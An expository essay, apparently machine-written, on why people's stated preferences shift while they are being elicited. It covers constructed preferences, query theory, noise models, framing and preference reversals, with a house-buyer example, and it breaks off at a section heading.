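# Why people's stated preferences shift while they are being elicited, and what revision changes before a high-stakes commitment

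## What preference elicitation is, and four explanations of unstable answers

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they want. Economists do it when they survey households about what cleaner air would be worth to them. Doctors do it before a patient consents to surgery, and companies that train language models do it when they pay people to say which of two replies is better. The questions may ask for a choice between two options, a rating, a price or a written instruction, and the people asking usually hope that the form doesn't affect what they learn.

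Since the 1960s, psychologists, economists and political scientists have found that people's stated preferences depend on how and when they are asked. People choose one option and then put a higher price on the other. They respond differently to a treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when described as having a 10% mortality rate. Many give answers that hardly correlate when they are asked the same political question twice, some months apart.

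How much unstable answers matter depends on what they are used for. A specification is the record of a person's wishes that someone or something will act on, such as a shopping list, an advance directive, or the limits a client gives a broker. A commitment is an act that rests on the specification and is hard or impossible to undo. A bad specification for a film recommendation wastes an evening, but one for surgery or a house can do much more harm, and the person may discover the error only after the commitment.

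Unstable answers violate invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking get the same answer. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) distinguishes description invariance, which requires that a preference not depend on how the options are described, from procedure invariance, which requires that it not depend on the method of asking. Economists care about both because their theory of choice assumes that people maximise utility, a number that stands for how much a person values each option. If the ranking of two options flips with the method, no single set of numbers can represent it, and it becomes unclear what a specification records.

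### Mara's offer

Suppose a buyer named Mara wants a house in a city where good ones sell within days. She cannot get to every viewing, so she asks an assistant, which could be a person or software, to make a binding offer for her as soon as something suitable comes up. The assistant needs to know the most she will pay, the longest commute she will accept, and the condition of house she will take. On Monday she says $450,000, 40 minutes, and nothing that needs major repairs. On Thursday the assistant asks the same questions in slightly different words. Mara has not had a pay rise or seen a house since Monday, but she now says $480,000, still 40 minutes, and that a new roof would be fine if the rest of the house is sound.

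Suppose that on Friday the assistant offers $475,000 for a house with a bad roof. The offer fits Mara's Thursday specification but conflicts with her Monday one in two ways. How the assistant should have handled this conflict depends on why her answers changed, and researchers have at least four explanations for such changes.

### Preferences that people build while answering

The best-known explanation is that people put a preference together while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Researchers call the result a constructed preference. Slovic introduces the idea with a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them. Values might exist in the way body temperature does, and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second umpire calls the pitches as they are, and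 people might know their values just as directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", which corresponds to constructed preferences. Slovic thinks the research fits this last view best.

Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as homes, jobs and surgical treatments. On this view, people making such decisions have no master list of preferences to read from. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson call such a person an "adaptive decision maker", who draws on a stock of strategies. A person may start from some number and adjust it, go by whichever attribute matters most, ignore whatever the options have in common, or bring in a new consideration that breaks the tie. Which strategy they use varies with time pressure, the complexity of the task, the wording and the form of the answer.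 In a later book that they edited under the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people use whatever cues are available, "even when these cues lead us astray".

Much of the evidence comes from gambles. Slovic recounts that he and Sarah Lichtenstein tested pairs of bets on players at a Las Vegas casino. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest win, and the other a small chance of a large one. For a typical pair, players chose the two bets about equally often. But when the same players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they put the higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, suspected an artefact and ran experiments meant to discredit the result. They put money at stake, controlled for thirteen possible flaws, and had economists run the experiments in case people behaved oddly around psychologists.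 They still found reversals between the bets people chose and the bets they priced higher.

The most developed account of how people construct preferences is query theory, which dates from 2007. It grew out of the idea, proposed in Weber and Johnson's *Constructing Preferences from Memory* (2006), that a preference is a product of memory and has memory's quirks.

1. A person who has to value something breaks the problem into smaller questions and puts them to memory one after another, mostly without noticing: what is good about this, and then what is bad about it.
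2. The task sets the sequence. Someone who must pick one CD out of three looks for merits first, and someone who must reject one looks for faults first. A home-owner who has to name a selling price thinks of the house's good points before its drawbacks, while a buyer may go the other way round.
3. Earlier answers suppress later ones. Recalling one set of facts makes competing facts harder to recall for a while. Weber and Johnson compare it to having a new telephone number almost on the tip of your tongue when a clerk reads out the old one, and the new one is gone.
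4. The person judges by what has turned up. Whichever side went first has the longer list and tends to win.

"What is the most you would pay for the right house?" and "At what price would you walk away?" are both questions about Mara's maximum price, but the first leads her to recall reasons to buy and the second leads her to recall reasons to stop. Her two answers can differ even if everything she recalls is true.

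Researchers test this by having people write down their thoughts before they choose. Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, used a version of a well-known problem in which a disease threatens 720 people. One programme has a certain outcome, and the other offers a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Half the participants read that the certain programme would save 240 people, and the other half read that 480 would die under it, which is the same outcome. The certain programme was chosen by 71% of the "saved" readers and 55% of the "die" readers. The "saved" readers listed an average of 1.18 more arguments for the certain programme than for the gamble, compared with 0.41 more among the "die" readers. They also tended to list those arguments earlier, although this difference narrowly missed statistical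 significance. Once the analysis accounted for the order and balance of arguments, the wording had no significant effect of its own on people's choices.

A sceptic could reply that people who already lean towards an option will naturally list arguments for it first, in which case the lists are a symptom. Experiments that impose the sequence are better evidence. Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, pooled results from 27 papers. Wording shifted the order of people's thoughts by about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest. But when experimenters manipulated the order, the effect of wording on choice fell from 0.92 standard deviations to 0.39. That is a large drop, and it leaves a fair amount over for something else to explain. (Two members of the team, Johnson and Weber, are also founders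 of the theory.)

The delay between giving reasons and answering also matters. In experiments by Hoch that Weber and Johnson describe, people gave reasons both for and against buying a product, then predicted whether they would buy it. Those who gave the reasons for buying first were more likely to predict a purchase. When Hoch put a delay between the reasons and the prediction, the reasons given last had more influence. An assistant who asks Mara about the merits of a bigger house and then immediately asks for her maximum price may therefore get a different number from one who waits.

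Weber and Johnson say that people construct preferences without building them afresh every time, but don't carry them around unchanged either. They also think that asking about a preference can have a lasting effect. In marketing research that they cite, asking people once whether they intended to buy a computer raised purchases over the following months by about a third.

If this is right, the person who asks is partly responsible for the answer. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote in 1993 that designers of surveys on environmental values should work as architects, who build a defensible expression of value, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover one. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw the same difficulty in medicine, where a doctor who informs a patient and lays out the options helps form the preference the patient then states, and has to do so without dominating the patient.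 For the assistant, this would mean that neither Monday's nor Thursday's answer is the true one, and that the priority is a sound process for reaching the final answer.

### Preferences that people report with error

Plott's experiments had failed to eliminate the reversals, but he still believed that people have stable preferences. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. As Sugden (2024) summarizes it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, each person has coherent preferences, but their decisions do not always reveal them. Many biases can influence what people do in an unfamiliar task, but with enough experience and enough at stake, they make considered choices that reflect what they wanted all along. A preference of this kind is called a latent preference. Much like the umpires' body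 temperature, it exists before the question is asked, and answers report it with error.

Economists have a standard way of writing down a latent preference with error. Say Mara is comparing house A, near her work, with house B, which is larger. The houses have fixed utilities for her, u_A and u_B. Each time someone asks, a random error lands on each utility, and she names whichever house has the higher total at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a certain skewed bell curve (the Gumbel distribution) with scale s, the probability that she names A is given by the logistic choice rule:

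P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = (u_A − u_B) / s

Here d is the utility gap in units of noise. When d is 0, she is indifferent and each answer is a coin toss. When d is 2, she picks A 88% of the time, which most people would call a clear preference. Yet if she is asked on two separate occasions, the probability that her answers differ (A then B, or B then A) is 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 21%. At d = 1, she picks A 73% of the time and switches 39% of the time. At d = 3, the figures are 95% and 9%.

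These rates are higher than intuition suggests, and the chance of at least one switch grows with the number of answers in a specification. If each of Mara's three limits comes down to a yes-or-no answer with d = 2, and the errors are independent, a second interview will reproduce all three answers only 49% of the time. About half the time, an assistant would see at least one limit "change" although her preferences had not. Switching alone in a repeated-question study therefore does not prove construction.

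The same formula also describes discovery. Experience reduces the noise without changing the utility gap, so if s falls to a third of its old value, d rises from 1 to 3 and switching drops from 39% to 9%.

This kind of error cannot bias answers in one direction on one question and in another direction on the next. In the casino, players chose the long shot about half the time but priced it higher 88% of the time. If both tasks had involved the same utility gaps and the same noise, the two shares would have been equal. Plott can answer that unfamiliar tasks produce bias as well as noise and that experience removes both, which makes his hypothesis a claim about what happens with practice.

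The evidence on that is mixed. Slovic reports that two teams eliminated reversals between bets in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, though reversals had persisted in an earlier experiment where participants could trade their bets. Sugden, working with Robin Cubitt, Graham Loomes and Chris Starmer, found that departures from the standard theory of choice under risk often persisted after repeated practice with real money. Even when reversals disappear, a market that takes money from people whenever they contradict themselves may have taught them to be consistent without bringing them closer to anything they wanted beforehand. House buyers also face very different conditions from those markets, since most people buy a house only a few times in their lives, years apart, and get no feedback on the houses they turned down.

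The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had a more basic complaint, which Sugden sets out. Plott treats rational choice as the normal case that needs no explaining and calls in psychology only for the exceptions. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that studied only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. If that carries over to preferences, the memory search that tilts Mara's answer is also the only means she has of finding out what she wants, and one cannot simply subtract the error and keep the rest. (Whether people who correct their own contradictions have found a preference or made one is a further dispute.)

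### Information that people read into the question

A third explanation is that a change of wording can change what people think they are being asked, because they usually have some idea why someone is asking. The first two explanations assume that the meaning stays the same. Norbert Schwarz's review *Self-reports* (1999) covers research in which the wording, format and context of questions strongly influence what people report about their behaviour and attitudes. It traces this influence partly to the ordinary rules of communication. Schaeffer and Presser, who study how to write survey questions, also note that people may interpret a questionnaire using conventions they learned in other social settings.

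The psychologists Craig McKenzie and Shlomi Sher have developed this idea furthest. People rate ground beef labelled "75% lean" higher than the same beef labelled "25% fat". The older explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations and the raters are being irrational. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the alternative explanation that people tend to mention what stands out, so "75% lean" suggests that beef is usually less lean than this. A listener who rates it higher has then made a reasonable inference. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) call two wordings information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker used. Unless the wordings meet this condition, they argue, different answers to logically equivalent wordings do not show that anyone is irrational.

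This changes what counts as a failure of invariance. If the assistant asks Mara whether she could manage "a commute of only 40 minutes", she learns that somebody who knows the market regards 40 minutes as short. If she then relaxes her limit, she has responded to evidence about what is available. That evidence might be wrong, since the assistant may have written "only" without thinking.

A default (an option that takes effect unless the person picks another) can carry information in the same way. McKenzie and colleagues had earlier found that when a policymaker makes organ donation the default, people infer that the policymaker probably favours donation. In *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence*, McKenzie, Leong and Sher (2020) studied the people who set defaults. They asked 146 students to imagine meeting a friend for lunch and preferring one of two restaurants. The students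 chose between two messages, each of which named one restaurant as the plan and offered the other on request. About 88% sent the message that made their preferred restaurant the plan. Zlatev and colleagues had reported that people set defaults no better than chance. McKenzie and colleagues reproduced that result with one of the original tasks (39% chose the better default) but got 62% after simplifying it, so confusing materials seem to explain much of the disagreement.

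How far people can treat a default as advice depends on whether the person who set it shares their interests. In a repeated game that McKenzie and colleagues cite from Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, default-setters chose the helpful default 98% of the time when their interests matched the other player's, but only 56% of the time, which is close to random, when their interests conflicted. Mara therefore has much less reason to treat a pre-filled maximum as advice if the assistant earns a commission that rises with the sale price.

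People also interpret the vague parts of a question differently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of raters judging whether a computer-written reply is "helpful". One takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, another practical. Each rater may be consistent from one week to the next, so asking again will not expose the problem. "Major repairs" is similarly vague. Mara may always take it to mean foundations and wiring, while the assistant may understand it to include the roof.

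### Answers with no opinion behind them

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many of them might as well have answered at random, and he concluded that they had no attitude for the question to measure. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. It is usually explained by people wanting to be cooperative or not wanting to look ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding a "don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers. They also warn against assuming that only uninformed people give non-attitudes. Someone who knows a great deal about houses, for example, may never have considered how old a boiler they would accept.

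The logistic choice rule cannot distinguish non-attitudes from indifference. Under the rule, a person who picks A in 75% of askings has a weak preference, with d of about 1.1, and it may be quite reasonable to act on it. A person who picks A in 50% of askings has d = 0, whether theyduly weighed the two houses and found them equally good or have no view at all. Ghafouri and colleagues make this point against models that treat all variation as reflecting some underlying utility. Stable answers do not guarantee a real preference either, because someone with no opinion who always picks the first option listed will look very stable until the order changes.

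Better tests check whether an answer survives rewording, agrees with related attitudes and predicts what the person does, as real attitudes tend to and non-attitudes tend not to. Ghafouri and colleagues tried a version of this on the kind of ratings developers use to train language models. When they removed the raters who contradicted themselves most, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of them, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that inconsistent raters push the results in a particular direction. It is weaker evidence that those raters had no opinions, because people can contradict themselves for any of the reasons above.

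A non-attitude is probably the most dangerous answer to include in a specification, because it looks like any other answer. If the assistant asks how old a boiler Mara will accept and she says "ten years" just to get to the next question, the assistant now has a firm limit that could rule out the best house of the year.

### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and different parts of a specification may have different explanations. Mara has commuted for years, so her figure of 40 minutes may well be a latent preference that she reports with little error. Her maximum price is more likely to be constructed, because she has never bought a house and has to work the figure out from her savings, her fears and whatever the question brings to mind. Her change of mind about the roof could be an inference, if the assistant mentioned roof repairs on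 Thursday as though everyone accepted them, or it could be a non-attitude.

A changed answer alone does not show which of the four explanations applies. The predictions below follow from each explanation and are not experimental findings.

| Explanation | Asked again in the same words | Given full information | Invited to revise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constructed preference | Similar answer while the same considerations are in mind; may differ after a delay or in a new setting | Answer changes, and the order in which the facts arrive affects where it ends up | New answer depends on which considerations the invitation brings up |
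| Latent preference with error | Mostly the same answer, with switches at the rate the logistic rule gives | Errors shrink and answers settle, whatever the order of the facts | Person corrects slips, mostly towards the answer they usually give, and then stays there |
| Information read into the question | Same answer, unless the person takes the repetition as a hint that the first answer was wrong | Wording matters less, because the person no longer needs it as a source of hints | Person may take the invitation itself as advice to change |
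| Non-attitude | Close to random over long gaps, or steady out of habit | Person may form an opinion for the first time, or say "don't know" if that is allowed | Changes without a pattern, or no change because nothing is at stake for the person |

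## Choosing how the user answers: choices, ratings or written instructions

In both interviews the assistant asked Mara to name limits. It could instead have shown her pairs of houses and asked which she preferred, had her score each house out of 100, or let her write a paragraph about what she wanted. The format matters because two formats can produce opposite rankings of the same options, even when a person answers carefully and consistently within each.

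### One person, two rankings

In a pair of bets like those in the casino experiment, the safe bet offers a 90% chance of $10, the long shot offers a 10% chance of $100, and both otherwise pay nothing. Their average payouts are close, at $9 for the safe bet and $10 for the long shot. Many people would rather play the safe bet but ask a higher price to sell the long shot, perhaps $20 compared with $8.50 for the safe bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

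A person who holds both rankings can lose money. A trader could sell them the long shot for $20, swap it for the safe bet, which the person says they prefer, and then buy the safe bet back for $8.50. The trader now has both bets again, and the person has lost $11.50 without playing either.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to produce the reversal. In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in 12 pairs and, about an hour later, named a selling price for each bet. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise. The results below cover six pairs that had no bets in common; the other six gave virtually identical results. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of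 them (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. When they marked the strength of each preference on a four-step scale, 65% never used the lowest step, and the preferences they later reversed were as strong as the others, so they weren't choosing at random between bets they found equally good.

A further experiment changed the price question by asking students to name the most they would pay for each bet. Another changed the stakes by having 14 students answer every question three times and then play the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. Each percentage below is a share of all the choices in the analysis.

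| Experiment | Price requested | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 173 students, imaginary bets | Selling | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets | Buying | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 students, real money | Selling | 32.1% | 4.8% |

As with the casino players, random error alone cannot explain such a lopsided result. The imbalance was smaller, but still present, when students gave buying prices instead of selling prices. Students selling a long shot asked an average of $3.56 more than its average payout, while those buying one offered slightly less than that payout.

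Grether and Plott tried to discredit these results in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). In their data, paying people according to their answers made reversals more common, although later work has questioned the measure behind that comparison. Many replications have followed. *Preference Reversals*, by Alós-Ferrer, Granic and colleagues (2016), reports that in most experiments people who choose the safe bet then price the long shot higher 40% to 80% of the time. When people choose the long shot, they price the safe bet higher in 5% to 30% of cases. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that the Las Vegas players also reversed on bets that lose money on average.

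Repeating a question in the same format does not reveal that the answer depends on the format. In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student three times chose a 35-in-36 chance of 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600. He priced the first bet at 400 points every time, the most he could win from it, and the second at 500, 650 and 550. An assistant that checked his answers only by repeating the same question would have found them very consistent, even though he always priced the bet he rejected above the one he chose.

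### Why prices favour the big prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for everything else. This works well enough for the safe bet, because its $10 prize is close to what the bet is worth. For the long shot, they would have to come down from the $100 prize to about $10, and they tend to stop too early. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so people compare the two prizes with each other and do the same with the chances of winning.

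The experiment with buying prices, which used 49 pairs of bets with varied prizes and losses, supports this account. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prizes was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−0.03). The possible losses strongly predicted which bet students chose (0.82) but did not affect which one they priced higher.

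*The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) attributes the overpricing to scale compatibility, the principle that people give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Prizes, unlike probabilities, are in dollars, so they get more weight when people state a price. The paper concludes that overpricing of long shots is the main cause of reversals, and it uses the same principle to explain a reversal in preferences about when to receive money.

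The principle also applies to trade-offs outside gambling. *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes* describes experiments in which an attribute received more weight when it served as the "currency" of the trade. Suppose the assistant asks Mara how many extra dollars she would pay for a commute ten minutes shorter. Dollars are the currency, so she gives them more weight and says $12,000, or $1,200 a minute. If it asks how many extra minutes she would accept to save $20,000, she gives minutes more weight and says ten, or $2,000 a minute. A house 15 minutes closer to work that costs $24,000 more is too expensive by her first answer, which values the time saved at $18,000, but worth the extra money by her second, which values it at $30,000.

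Choices also have a bias, which researchers call the prominence effect: people tend to choose the option that is better on the attribute they consider most important. In *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, Irwin, Slovic and colleagues compared improvements in air quality with improvements in consumer goods. Air quality did relatively better when people chose between the two, and consumer goods did relatively better when people said what they would pay. A city could justify either policy by picking the format, and neither format is obviously neutral.

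Some researchers doubt that shifting weights are the right explanation. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) argue that people combine the same impressions by different rules. Under some conditions, their data fit a model in which people add probability and prize when rating how attractive a bet is, and multiply them when pricing it. Suppose someone scores the safe bet 0.9 for probability and 0.08 for prize, and the long shot 0.1 for probability and 0.8 for prize. Adding gives 0.98 for the safe bet and 0.90 for the long shot, so the safe bet gets the better rating. Multiplying gives 0.072 and 0.080, so the long shot gets the higher price. If this is right, an assistant could not turn Mara's prices into her ratings just by correcting for the extra weight of money.

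In Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' model, a person chooses according to the true value of each bet, but each price they state includes a random error, and the long shot's price is too high on average. Suppose the bets differ in value by $2, the person overprices the long shot by $3 on average, and the remaining error in the price difference follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2. Someone who prefers the safe bet will then price the long shot higher 69% of the time, while someone who prefers the long shot will price the safe bet higher less than 1% of the time. With the same random error but no overpricing, both figures would be 16%.

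In a second experiment, they tried to remove the overpricing by having people rank the bets instead of pricing them, and reversals fell sharply. Ranking is useful when someone needs an ordering more than a number. Mara can rank six houses without putting a dollar value on any of them, but ranking won't give her a maximum price, which has to be in dollars.

### Choices compared with written instructions

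Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two as ways of instructing an AI. They had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write a prompt describing how they liked to choose. One AI agent received a person's choices, another received the prompt, and both predicted what the person would pick from 13 new pairs. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time. Participants had a reason to write carefully, because an agent's decisions could determine their bonus.

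The agent with the choices predicted 74% of the new decisions correctly and the agent with the prompt 71%. An agent that had no information about the person scored 65%, so the choices added nine points and the prompts six. Two choices matched the average prompt, as long as they came from the harder questions or from those designed to expose departures from standard theory. With two choices from easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better, the agent scored only 68%.

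When Claude wrote a description from each person's 13 choices, under the same instructions, an agent using that description scored 73%, so text itself was not the obstacle. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the ones people wrote. People seem to know more about their preferences than they manage to write down, and an assistant could help by drafting instructions from Mara's choices for her to correct. The benefit depends on which model writes the draft, since GPT-5.4's descriptions did no better than the human ones.

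Choices helped most with people whose preferences were hard to describe. Some participants preferred a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but preferred a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second question only divides both probabilities by four, so standard theory predicts the same preference. For each such departure from the theory, accuracy was 4.1 points lower with the prompt and 2.6 points lower with the choices.

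Letting users pick their own format doesn't reliably give them the one that works better. In Ellis and Huang's study, choices worked better for 46% of the participants, prompts worked better for 28%, and the rest did equally well with both. When participants decided which agent would act for them, 56% of those who did better with one agent picked that agent, a rate Ellis and Huang could not distinguish from guessing. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were poor.

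The comparison favours choices in one respect, because success was also measured against a set of choices. If choosing gives too much weight to one attribute, an agent that learns from choices will copy the bias and score well for it. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when stated and revealed preferences diverge, for instance because people are impatient or want to look good, it may be unclear which are true. Lotteries also have few attributes, all of which the participants could see, while a house has dozens. Mara can write in one sentence that she is allergic to cats or must be near her father's nursing home, but no reasonable number of choices between pairs of houses will reveal either.

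Written instructions fail when the writer overlooks something. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. A few sample choices might have caught that. But if an assistant uses both formats without an explicit rule for when they disagree, the outcome may depend on which company's model it runs on. The two Claude agents made different predictions in a quarter of cases, and a Claude agent with both kinds of information followed the prompt in 67% of these. For GPT-5.4 the figure was 49%.

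### General priorities and concrete requests

Written or spoken instructions can be abstract ("a comfortable home") or concrete ("no stairs to the front door"). Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied the difference using an existing dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. The 1,396 participants first rated how important seven qualities of a reply were to them, such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then rated 29,347 replies from 21 language models, usually seeing several replies to the same prompt.

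Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of the text, and length, which the survey never mentioned, had the strongest link with ratings. A reply one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no reliable match between people's stated priorities and their ratings when they used text features to measure qualities, such as the number of cautionary phrases as a stand-in for safety. When they used other participants' impressions instead, they found that people who said they cared more about a quality gave relatively higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it.

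So the priorities were informative about perceived qualities, but much less so about concrete features such as length. How a person ranked the seven qualities did not detectably predict how much length affected their ratings, but what they wrote in their own words did. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more, even when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. The estimate is rough because the rules used to identify these requests missed most of the indirect ones.

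The practical gain was also small. A general model ranked 65.8% of reply pairs correctly. Adding this feedback raised that by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model with no personal information raised it by 1.11. Participants had a median of six conversations each, too few to estimate an individual's tastes well. In Mara's case, this is a reason to ask directly about the few concrete features that could ruin a purchase rather than infer them from a handful of reactions.

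People can also be wrong about what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people who handle email at work made 750 choices about which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft. Their choices depended mainly on how much effort the email would take, and urgency had no effect overall. Yet afterwards they ranked urgency as the most important reason. A rule based on their stated rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, while one based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%.

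Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which seems too strong. Participants gave urgency an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, so they thought both mattered about equally. They mistakenly believed that urgency had influenced their choices. The timing of the question may have made this worse, since urgency appeared in 20% of the reasons people gave while choosing and in 66% of their reflections at the end. To learn why Mara rejected a house, the assistant should probably ask right away.

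### What ratings can and cannot show

A rating lets a person judge one option at a time and shows how strongly they feel, which a choice alone doesn't show. But a person can rate everything highly. In the chatbot dataset that Chen and colleagues used, the average importance was about 89 out of 100 for factuality and 90 for helpfulness, and 33 people gave all seven qualities the same score. If Mara gives price, commute and condition 90 each, the assistant still doesn't know which she would sacrifice. Rating actual houses is more informative, because a house that is good in one way will usually be worse in another.

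Ratings also depend on whether people read or hear the options. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had one group read pairs of chatbot replies and another group hear the same words in a synthetic voice. The reply with the higher average rating was the same in both groups for only 53 of 100 prompts, about what chance would give. Agreement improved when Broukhim and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal ratings, so close calls explain part of the result. Because different people read and listened, the study doesn't show how often one person's preference would change with the format. Still, the result gives the assistant a reason to present all listings the same way, either aloud or on a screen.

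### Ranges and "cannot say"

A single price or a forced choice makes a preference look exact whether or not it is. Mara might be comfortable with any maximum between $440,000 and $470,000, so "$450,000" is just one of many figures she could have given. Decision times offer some evidence of such imprecision. In the first experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, 141 students chose between bets and took longer over choices that their prices later contradicted. This would be expected if such reversals happen mostly when two bets are close in value and the prices are noisy. For the rarer kind of reversal, however, the difference appeared under only one of two payment schemes. If Mara pauses for a long time before choosing between two houses, the assistant may therefore have some evidence that she values them about equally, which her choice alone wouldn't show.

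The assistant can record a range by asking Mara for the highest price at which she would certainly buy a house and the lowest price at which she would certainly refuse. Between the two figures, it must check with her before bidding. Checking takes time, which matters where houses sell within days, and a very wide range would leave the assistant few decisions it could make alone. The reason to use ranges is the evidence that exact figures are often spurious. That evidence does not show whether people who give ranges end up happier with what they buy.

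A person asked to rank two options may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. Economists usually assume that this doesn't happen, and call such preferences incomplete when it does. Improving one option slightly helps to distinguish incompleteness from indifference. If Mara is indifferent between a quiet house and a bright one, taking $2,000 off the price of the quiet one should make her prefer it. If she still cannot choose, she probably has no settled way of trading quiet against light, and the assistant should not treat the houses as interchangeable.

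A "cannot say" option gives her a way to report this, and it also reveals non-attitudes that a forced answer would hide. People do use such options. Chen and colleagues report that in the chatbot conversations where participants picked their own topic, 21% of the answers about whether a reply reflected the participant's values were "not applicable". That label covers both people for whom values were irrelevant and people who could not tell, so the assistant should offer "doesn't matter to me" and "I can't decide" separately. It can ignore the attribute after the first answer, but should ask again before bidding after the second. Some people will say "I can't decide" just to finish sooner, so it makes sense to limit the option to questions where a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

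### Two houses for Mara

Suppose two houses are for sale at $450,000 each. House A is 20 minutes from Mara's work. House B is 40 minutes away but has a basement flat that would bring in $1,000 a month. The table shows answers Mara could plausibly give without changing her mind about anything, and what an assistant would do if it took each answer literally.

| Format | Mara's answer | What the assistant does |
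| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice | "House A" | Bids on A |
| Highest price for each | $455,000 for A, $480,000 for B | Bids on B, which is $30,000 under her limit, compared with $5,000 for A |
| Importance ratings | Commute 90, cost 90, condition 95 | Has no basis for preferring either |
| Written instructions | "A sound house within 40 minutes of work, up to $450,000" | Bids on whichever it sees first |
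| Range | Certainly up to $440,000 and certainly not above $480,000, for either house | Calls her before bidding |

The rent weighs more when she names prices because it is already in dollars, while the commute weighs more when she chooses because she considers it most important. Averaging her answers would not help, since there is no house halfway between A and B. The assistant could instead have her write down anything that would rule a house out, then show her a few pairs of houses that make her give up one good thing for another. To find her maximum price, it could ask whether she would buy a particular house at a particular price or keep looking, which is closer to the decision she faces than coming up with a figure herself. If she still chooses A but prices B higher, the assistant has good reason to call her before making a binding offer on either.

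## Wording and ordering the questions

Whatever format the assistant uses, the wording and order of its questions can each change Mara's answers, even when nothing else changes. Researchers call it a framing effect when people answer differently because the same options are described in different words, and an order effect when they answer differently because the questions or options come in a different order.

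### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They devised the disease problem with 600 lives at stake, and Wall and colleagues later adapted it to 720. Among students who read that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Among those who read that 400 people would die under it, only 22% did, although the options were the same.

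Later studies have found a smaller effect. Many Labs, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in 36 samples, found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) found 0.69 among 88,181 people in 47 countries. That is roughly equivalent to 65% choosing the certain programme in the "saved" version and 35% in the "die" version. By the same conversion, the original effect was about 1.2. Rachev and colleagues had expected a larger effect than Many Labs found because people were under stress, and participants who worried more about the coronavirus were slightly more sensitive to the wording. The effect also varied substantially between countries, so the average is a poor guide to how far a particular person's answers will move.

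Similar effects appear in choices between medical treatments. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) gave three groups of people data on surgery and radiation therapy. All three groups found surgery more attractive when the data showed the probability of living rather than of dying. They also found it more attractive when they saw life expectancy instead of cumulative probabilities. A doctor who avoids loaded words can therefore still influence the patient through the choice of statistic.

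### Why losses make people gamble

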